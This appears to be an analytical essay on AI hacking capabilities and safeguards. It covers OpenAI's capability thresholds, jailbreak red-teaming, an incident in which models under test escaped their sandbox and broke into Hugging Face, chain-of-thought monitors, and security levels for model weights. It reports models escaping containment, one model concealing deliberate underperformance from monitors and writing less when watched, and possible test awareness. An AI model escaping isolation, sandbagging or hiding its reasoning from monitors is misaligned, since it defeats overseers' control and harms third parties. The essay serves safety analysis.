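OpenAI's evidence in November 2025 was mixed. Its puzzle score had nearly tripled in three months, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved most of the cyber-range scenarios it was tested on. But the security firm Irregular found the model about as good at hacking as GPT-5 or slightly worse. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one.

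The difference probably came partly from how each tester ran the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to the model's ability to keep working on long tasks by condensing its earlier work when its context window fills up. Irregular did not have time to make full use of this feature, so the low scores it reported were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

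OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model was below High but recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards. The company said it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". On December 10, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced that the company was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that OpenAI gave no date for the first model to reach High, but the rule did not depend on a date because it applied to every new model.

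OpenAI judged its next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. This was the first model to pass OpenAI's warning thresholds, called "canary thresholds", on all three kinds of test.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
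| Cyber-range scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test for consistency. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, a difference of three percentage points is about three attempts, which could easily be chance. The cyber ranges give better evidence of a real change. In one scenario, earlier models had succeeded only when testers told them which memory addresses to attack, but GPT-5.3-Codex found them without help.

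Irregular's results were again less dramatic. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's most demanding test, which requires a model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. On some simpler challenges it scored below GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model that OpenAI had not treated as High, though Irregular ran the two with different software. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the new model was High but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported, however, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high'".

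### Which safeguards were ready in February 2026

OpenAI's main new safeguard was a monitor that screened requests and answers about cybersecurity, using the same two-stage design as its biology monitor. OpenAI could block dangerous content, send risky requests to a weaker model, or restrict accounts that kept making them. It had also trained the model to refuse clearly harmful tasks, such as stealing passwords.

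OpenAI says these safeguards took months of work, so it did not build them all in the eight weeks after its December announcement. It already had some monitoring and refusal training from an earlier programming model. It could probably meet such a short deadline because it was mostly extending existing systems.

The monitor still had serious weaknesses when the model was released. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught about 78% of dangerous requests and 89% of dangerous answers. Only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were dangerous. False alarms are more of a problem in cybersecurity than in most fields, because a request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

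Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found 6 complete ones and 14 partial ones. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have blocked. In about 10 hours, AISI developed a jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each request. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks its testers had found, because other safeguards would still catch many attackers, and said it would fix the jailbreaks later. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, it had fixed the universal jailbreaks that AISI found.

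OpenAI launched a separate programme for vetted users on the same day as the model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes how security professionals can use advanced hacking functions if they prove who they are, and how invited teams can use still more permissive models. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work. It still monitors verified users, who can lose their access.

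This was a loose form of managed access. Anyone who logged in could use the model's hacking abilities by default, and only people who often used the riskiest functions had to prove their identity. The arrangement put little ongoing burden on ordinary programmers, but it gave defenders little head start. OpenAI expected other companies to release similar models soon, including ones that anyone could download, which reduced the benefit of holding back its own.

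The largest gap was inside OpenAI. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its programming models for five months, but the system reviewed a model's actions only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could not prevent harm. It also said that its Preparedness Framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require safeguards for internal use only if a model had both High hacking ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. But it had no robust test for the ability to work independently and relied on indirect measures.

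Waiting for both abilities was reasonable in principle, since a model that soon loses track of its plans is unlikely to carry out a long attack by itself. But without a good test, OpenAI could not tell when a model had the second ability. It had acted against misuse by customers because it could not rule out the danger, but it did not apply the same standard to its own use of the model. About five months later, its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face.

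### How well the forecasts held up

The tests began to fail as warnings just as models became capable enough to worry about. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a restricted group in spring 2026, solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

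AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) so that it can compare new models with old ones. Its horizons therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and it found that the newest models would probably improve further with more.

Tests on undefended networks also don't show how a model would fare against people trying to stop it. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios in December 2025 that defenders would catch long, repetitive attacks by models "pretty easily". Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who may also be improving with the help of AI. Such tests cost far more, however, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.

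Avoiding detection requires a very high success rate, which time horizons cannot yet measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Otherwise the faulty tasks alone could keep every model below 99%. A bank can therefore learn little from a model's 20-hour horizon at 50% success about whether the model could stay hidden in its network for 20 hours.

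Large jumps between models are another problem, because a smooth trend predicts how much notice developers will get on average, and a single jump can use up most of it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above AISI's 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the second of AISI's two simulated networks, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The model's name had not changed, so a developer that tests only new releases could miss such an improvement.

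Several forecasts underestimated how fast capabilities would grow. In November 2025, METR thought further development of OpenAI's models was unlikely to produce a 20-hour horizon within six months, which would have required a doubling about every 2.1 months. But the estimated horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, which is a doubling every two months.

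In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low case of 15 hours and a high case of 40. By March, Cotra thought this "much too conservative" because of Opus 4.6 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But that model's estimated horizon was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the January forecast now looks better than Cotra feared.

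Some people also think the trend lines overstate AI capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the fastest rate in the table. If the same were true of hacking, a developer that relied on benchmarks would build its safeguards well over a year too early.

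However, Naam's comparison is about research, where goals are often vague and success is hard to check. Hacking is more like the benchmarks, because a hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. The Hugging Face break-in was also an attack on a real company. By August 2026, six months after its first High model, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. A warning set at a quarter of the dangerous level would give more notice than that, even at the fastest doubling time in the table.

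## OpenAI's summer of 2026: late safeguards and paused training

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already had monitors that might have raised the alarm, but it was not running them on that test. Over the next six weeks, it stopped and restarted parts of its research while extending the monitors and rebuilding its models' training environments. During this work, it found that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking.

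### What OpenAI monitored before July

Before the break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the two kinds of work it considered riskiest, according to its account of August 18. One was its staff's use of its best models, mainly as coding agents. The other was large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Both combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitors covered a large majority of internal coding use and many of the large training runs, but not the tests that led to the break-in.

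These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It also believes that the safeguards then protecting its public products would have prevented the incident.

Both findings probably make the safeguards look more effective than they would have been. OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so the monitor would have been less able to recognise it in July. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had already received several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed a model reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that on-call staff traced a June 27 alert from a security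 tool to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After a related security incident in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The activity that ended in the break-in began the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. OpenAI accepted that it should have responded to some of them earlier. It now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Without such a rule, an extra day's warning in July might have ended the same way as the June alert.

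### Why OpenAI left the tests unmonitored

OpenAI has only partly explained why the tests had no monitors. It put its monitors where it thought the risk was highest, and it misjudged the risk of the tests. Pachocki's admission that the company had underestimated the model supports this explanation. The technical report adds that restrictions on network access "balanced security and utility" based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time, because some work needed web pages or software packages. That explains why the isolation was incomplete, but not why there were no monitors.

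OpenAI's own accounts of its monitoring also differ. On August 18 it said training runs were one of the two main things it monitored. In its technical report, published eight days later, it said the monitoring had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". If the second description is more accurate, the hacking test was typical of OpenAI's research in being unmonitored.

The expanded monitoring uses a lot of computing power, which is a plausible reason OpenAI did not monitor its hacking tests, but OpenAI has not given that reason. The purpose of the tests does not explain the lack of monitoring either. OpenAI runs them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, because blocking would hide what the model can do, but a monitor that only watches and alerts people would have left the scores unchanged. OpenAI's statements do not make clear whether anyone considered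 monitoring these tests and decided against it.

OpenAI had foreseen the danger in general terms. In its April 2025 framework, fifteen months before the break-in, it warned that a model with High hacking ability that could also work independently for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and then undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. Fortune (2026) reported the view of Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that people had long expected this kind of failure and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent it. Her second point holds for training models to stay within bounds of their own accord, but detecting a model that has gone out of bounds is easier, if OpenAI's retrospective finding is even roughly correct.

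What OpenAI lacked was a date, since it had no robust test of whether a model could work independently.

### From the break-in to Astra's release

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and told the public on July 21. It immediately stopped running its best models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each remaining workload to decide whether it could safely resume.

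For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training. It did not give the exact dates of this pause. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role in the break-in |
| Following weeks | OpenAI pauses training of models intended for release for two weeks |
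| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI describes the pause and the cost of its new safeguards |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large training run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |

The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company described its new measures as part of a general tightening as models improve, not only a reaction to the break-in.

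The dates only partly support this. OpenAI got the worrying results from its evaluations of Astra in the few days before August 7, so they cannot be why it stopped work in July. Without the break-in, OpenAI might not have started rebuilding its research environments until it saw those results, about two and a half weeks later than it did.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. But it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

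### What the new safeguards cost

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more computing power. The investigators read the model's available reasoning and its whole sequence of actions, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

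OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its most advanced public model in July. On August 7, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra that involves tools.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to inference compute, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads and applies only to the work being monitored. If monitored work made up 30% of the company's inference, for example, its total inference compute would rise by 6%. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the extra compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

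The overhead may well fall. The first published version of Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had a similar overhead, and Anthropic cut it to around 1% within a year. But most of that reduction came from using lightweight detectors as a first stage, and OpenAI's system already does this. It also has to judge long sequences of actions, which is harder than judging a single answer.

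Isolating risky work took more engineering. OpenAI moved it into stronger sandboxes, put more than one layer of controls between it and the internet, and removed shared services that a model might exploit. These changes were meant to prevent a single compromised program from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI is also automating tests in which its own models attack these boundaries.

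OpenAI wrote that this work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no total in money, computing power or staff time. When the large run restarted on August 28, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Monitoring can also disrupt customers' work. OpenAI put a similar monitor on the public version of Astra, and it warned on September 1 that the system might mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running tasks and those with no obvious connection to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, may be able to review a paused task and continue it, but for developers using OpenAI's programming interface, the task ends. OpenAI did not estimate in the September statement how often this would happen.

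The safeguards' effect on people who defend computer systems is easier to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on tasks that require a working demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide what to repair first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access level OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. On tasks that imitate an attack to test a network's defences, it completed 7.4% with ordinary access and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue. The safeguards therefore remove most of this help from unvetted defenders.

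Safeguards in biology became stricter too. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra also answered fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

### Why safety research moved first

As the new environments became available, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into them first. It did not give a reason, but the most likely one is that other work depended on the results. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before it restarted the largest run. It planned to get this evidence from smaller training runs and tests, which also needed a secure place to run.

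An invented example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose one team does all the moving, and needs one week to move the alignment tests and three to move the large training run. The tests take two weeks to run. If the team moves the tests first, they finish in week 3, the large run is in place by week 4, and training can restart then. If it moves the large run first, the run is in place by week 3, but the tests aren't moved until week 4 and finish in week 6, so training restarts two weeks later than if the tests had been moved first.

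Gan gives another reason, which is that early safety research protects more of the development still to come. Both reasons also show a disadvantage of building safeguards late. OpenAI's emergency restrictions evidently applied to some safety research, because that research also runs capable models with tools, so the lack of one safeguard temporarily delayed work on others.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

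By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had retired the puzzles and the web-application benchmark that it had based its February High rating on, because models had become too good at both. It replaced them with harder benchmarks and with attacks on real software. Irregular, the security firm that had tested OpenAI's earlier models, also ran its own tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
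| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks in several stages | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated, because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol and found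 two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most persuasive evidence came from two long trials against widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but gave Astra no ideas and did not steer its research. In one trial, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account on an operating system into one with full control.

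Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and it succeeded only 52% of the time on exercises in avoiding detection.

OpenAI's published trials do not prove that Astra met the definition of Critical, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the trials cover one browser and one operating system. But tests of this kind show only the least a model can do, and Astra succeeded in both trials within two days each, so it is hard to believe that it could break no other systems. Astra's results on Sandbox Bench are also a warning for OpenAI, because it broke nearly half of the targets modelled on the company's own software. OpenAI says it does not rely on those components alone to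 contain a model.

### The safeguards at release

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests by having other models search for prompts that defeated its earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of the training data, to test whether Astra could also resist attacks it hadn't been trained on.

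Refusal is the first layer, backed by the classifiers and account restrictions that OpenAI had been strengthening since February. Before release, OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks and addressed the ones it found. Four outside companies then attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In February, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex with known universal jailbreaks still unfixed.

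OpenAI built a test based on the break-in to check for dangers that come from the model itself. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting target in the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after the target in 56% of trials in one version of the test, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that passing such tests does not prove that a model is reliable, partly because the model may realise it is being tested.

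More seriously, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI told both models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught Sol almost every time but Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning, or how to phrase it, in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI did not have time to test whether Astra could evade monitors during long tasks.

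OpenAI's monitors also read a model's actions, which are harder to disguise. In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the tempting target, and a monitor that could read the full record caught every successful attack. Astra hid its reasoning mostly when OpenAI told it to, but in this experiment it also wrote less after merely learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

These results affect when to build a monitor that reads reasoning, because it is most valuable while models still reveal their plans and will eventually stop being useful if each new model can conceal more. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all research with tools just as this period may have been ending. The public monitor also runs alongside the model without holding up each action, so some harm can happen before it intervenes.

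OpenAI kept changing its safeguards after the release. On September 29 it added an appendix to the system card for "dots", agents powered by Astra that run all the time. Monitoring such agents takes more computing power the more hours they work. The company's November account of its safeguards begins with the research stage, where the gap had been in July.

### Whether the framework required a full halt

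Under its 2025 rule, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a standard for such models. In August 2026, however, it stopped only the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls. Some of Astra's training and testing was running on August 18.

Fortune interpreted the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold. Axios described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as keeping an old promise to act if capabilities outpaced safety. On August 7, OpenAI called the framework "a guide" for identifying progress and planning its response, which is weaker than a commitment.

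One possible defence, though a weak one, is that on August 7 OpenAI had not yet found Astra to be Critical and only could not rule it out. The blogger Goryachev quotes a statement from the same day in which OpenAI said it was treating Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's framework also calls for extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, although the instruction to halt appears only beside the threshold itself.

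The plainest reading of the text is that all work on Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had finished defining its requirements, which it was still doing in the weeks after August 7. The better defence is that the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified a standard, and that the controls it announced on August 7 were that standard. They included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. The halt could then end almost as soon as it began. But a standard would also state how well each control has to work, and OpenAI had only listed the controls.

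A complete halt might not have been the safest choice, since it would also have stopped tests of the model and its safeguards. Anthropic had removed a similar promise from its policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by writing the standard in the nearly sixteen months between publishing the framework and finding that Astra might be Critical. A written standard takes almost no resources to maintain, so by the start-date formula it should have been ready as soon as there was any real chance of needing it. With a standard written, OpenAI could also have moved some workloads to secure environments before August.

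### The bill for being late

OpenAI's published figures allow only a rough comparison between what happened and the computing power that earlier monitoring would have used. If OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all research with tools on February 5, when it released its first High model, it would have run the wider system for 165 days by July 20. If monitoring used 20% as much computing power as the newly covered work, the total would equal what that work used in 33 days.

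| Cost | Late, as it happened | Wider monitoring from February 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the uncovered work until July 20 | None | 33 days of that work's inference compute |
| Training of models for release | Stopped for 14 days | Probably little or no stoppage |
| Largest planned run | On hold for up to 39 days | Unknown, since OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment |
| Rebuilding research environments | Unknown | Unknown, but possible without an emergency stop |
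| Investigation and redirected staff | Unknown | Probably small |
| Damage to Hugging Face and others | Unknown | Probably avoided, if staff had acted on the alarm |

The 39-day figure depends on the assumption that the hold began on July 20. The size of each workload is also unknown. If the uncovered work and the two kinds of paused training all used the same amount of computing power each day, the delays lost up to 53 days' worth of computing, and the monitoring would have used 33 days' worth.

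But in February nobody knew there would be a break-in. On those figures, monitoring from February would have justified the computing it used only if OpenAI thought the chance of such a stoppage by July was at least 62%. Monitoring from May 26, around the time OpenAI's staff first saw a model reach the internet without permission, would have used 11 days' worth of computing and been justified at a chance of about 21%.

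These percentages are too high as a guide to what OpenAI should have done, because they leave out every item marked unknown and the chance of a much worse accident. Hugging Face had to deal with intruders in its systems and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The comparison also makes delay look better than it should by treating paused training as lost computing power. OpenAI could have used the idle machines for something else, but a company in a race probably minds the lost weeks more. On the other hand, the 20% figure is for the system OpenAI built in August, and an earlier one might have had a higher figure or caught less.

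OpenAI could also have monitored only its hacking tests at first, then extended the system to the rest of its research as the overhead fell. In these tests, a model tries to break into something with the blocking classifiers switched off. The tests almost certainly use far less computing power than the large training runs. If they made up a tenth of the uncovered work, monitoring them from February would have used as much computing power as 3.3 days of all the uncovered work, and would have been worthwhile at about a 6% chance of the same stoppage.

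## Protecting model weights from theft by states

Protecting a model's weights from a government determined to steal them would take years, and no AI company can do it yet. By comparison, OpenAI spent about six weeks extending its monitors and rebuilding training environments after the Hugging Face break-in.

Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can fill terabytes of storage and are expensive to create. RAND (2024), which has shaped many companies' security plans, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen copy is cheap by comparison. A thief needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

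A single theft of model weights can undo years of work on other safeguards, because the company cannot recall the copy. The copy comes without the classifiers, monitors and identity checks that the company runs around its own model. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a thief can remove it. Jeffrey Ladish reports in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that researchers at Palisade Research, the nonprofit Ladish runs, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

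The size of model weights helps defenders. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, and that a thief would struggle to smuggle them out unnoticed. One defence is to cap the rate at which data can leave the network. If the weights fill two terabytes and the cap is one megabyte a second, copying them out takes about 23 days, which gives monitors time to notice. A cap does much less to protect research ideas. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, notes that a valuable algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code.

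Once anyone can download a comparable model, a stolen one gives the thief little advantage. The harm from theft therefore depends on how long a new capability takes to spread, and would be small if Chinese developers were close behind American ones. Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on the highest level of security, answers that rivals would then have more reason to sabotage each other's models. Strong security would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of a data centre. If so, the defences remain useful even when the weights are no longer worth stealing.

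### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then defined five security levels by which attackers a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
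| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data enforced by hardware, four independent layers |
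| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much priority a state gives to stealing the weights. RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year but give top priority to only a handful. In a top-priority operation, an intelligence agency might bribe or threaten staff, tamper with equipment before delivery, and use software flaws that nobody else knows about.

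In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It warned that some of the work could take years. Its experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. If the second group is right, a developer could spend years on SL5 and still have its weights stolen.

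RAND generally advises organisations to finish one level before investing in the next. But an organisation that has to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest parts of the higher levels straight away. This probably applies to every leading AI developer. In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. These are only informed guesses, but they suggest slow progress.

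### How long the highest level would take

Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from about two years to five. Ladish read an early version of RAND's study as suggesting that some of the research alone could take five years. Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, said in May 2025 that it wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a two-to-three-year government programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo warns that if national security came to depend on such protection tomorrow, the United States would still be years away from having it.

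In March 2026 the task force published the first version of a standard for SL5. It focuses on requirements that developers must plan for years ahead, such as those for buildings and hardware. The task force argues that this work has to start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

That may be too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and states would have a strong incentive to steal such a model. To have SL5 ready by January 2027, a developer would have needed to start in January 2025 if the work takes two years, in January 2024 if it takes three, and in January 2022 if it takes five. If it takes three years, work should have begun before RAND published its full list of measures.

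Nevo divides the work into five parts. The table also includes obstacles that Thiergart describes.

| Part | What has to be done | Why it is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Develop components that resist tampering and protect weights while in use | Suppliers must turn laboratory research into products |
| Buildings | Construct secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars | A feasibility study and a pilot have to come first |
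| Staff | Vet everyone with sensitive access | US security clearances take too long, and many engineers are foreign citizens |
| Software | Audit and rewrite insecure code | A leading laboratory can have up to billions of lines of it |
| Government help | Test defences with real intelligence methods and share warnings | Several agencies must cooperate, and company staff need clearance to see secrets |

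Buildings and hardware probably determine when the work will finish, because builders cannot settle a building's design until somebody has tested the equipment it will house. Staff vetting can begin before the building exists, although Nevo thinks it may require changes to employment law.

A partial solution could be ready sooner. Nevo recommends small pilot centres that run finished models but do not train them. Such a centre could also be used in an emergency to secure a model that turns out, after training, to be more dangerous than its developer expected. But it would not protect the weights during training, and a thief who had already copied them would keep the copy.

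Most of the public progress in 2026 consisted of documents rather than working systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for SL5 centres that run trained models, with one-way data links. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, looked for gaps in the security of existing centres. For a workshop that month, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the task force's SL5 requirements, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data centre security. Weight security still had no finished standard like those published for post-quantum encryption in 2024.

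### What strict security costs researchers

At SL5, staff would do most of their work on the weights inside a network with no outside connection. Someone would supervise everyone who had access, and guards would routinely inspect devices. If a critical system failed, engineers could not plug in an outside device to find the fault, because security would take priority over keeping the service running. Some of RAND's experts wanted to let only a few dozen people use the weights, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

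Few figures exist for what this would cost. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said the estimate was not well calibrated. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, describes someone at a company with fewer than 30 employees who worried that the whole team might have to stop its research to reach the required security.

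Larger companies would struggle too. Governments protect secrets by telling people only what their jobs require, but Thiergart thinks AI companies would lose too much productivity if they did the same. Moving engineers to remote data centres would also be very hard, since few want to live there. In 2026 Anthropic built prototype secure environments, partly to measure how much they would slow its staff, but its public updates include no figure.

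More researchers can work with a model safely if they run experiments through a well-designed interface that does not let them copy the weights. RAND thinks this would significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity, although researchers who need to inspect or change the weights directly would benefit less.

Strict security is expensive to run, so there is a strong case for building it early and switching it on late. Suppose its running cost is 60% of the harm it prevents. If it had to run from the day it was finished, then under the start-date formula it should be ready when the chance that the capability has arrived reaches 60%. If the developer could keep it on standby for a twentieth of the running cost, it should be ready when that chance reaches only 7%.

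The SL5 Task Force (2026) has adopted this approach. It wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, so they would need at least six months' warning. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, the warning would have to come at less than a third of the dangerous horizon. More than 50 people are contributing to the task force, including national security leaders and decision-makers from AI laboratories and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

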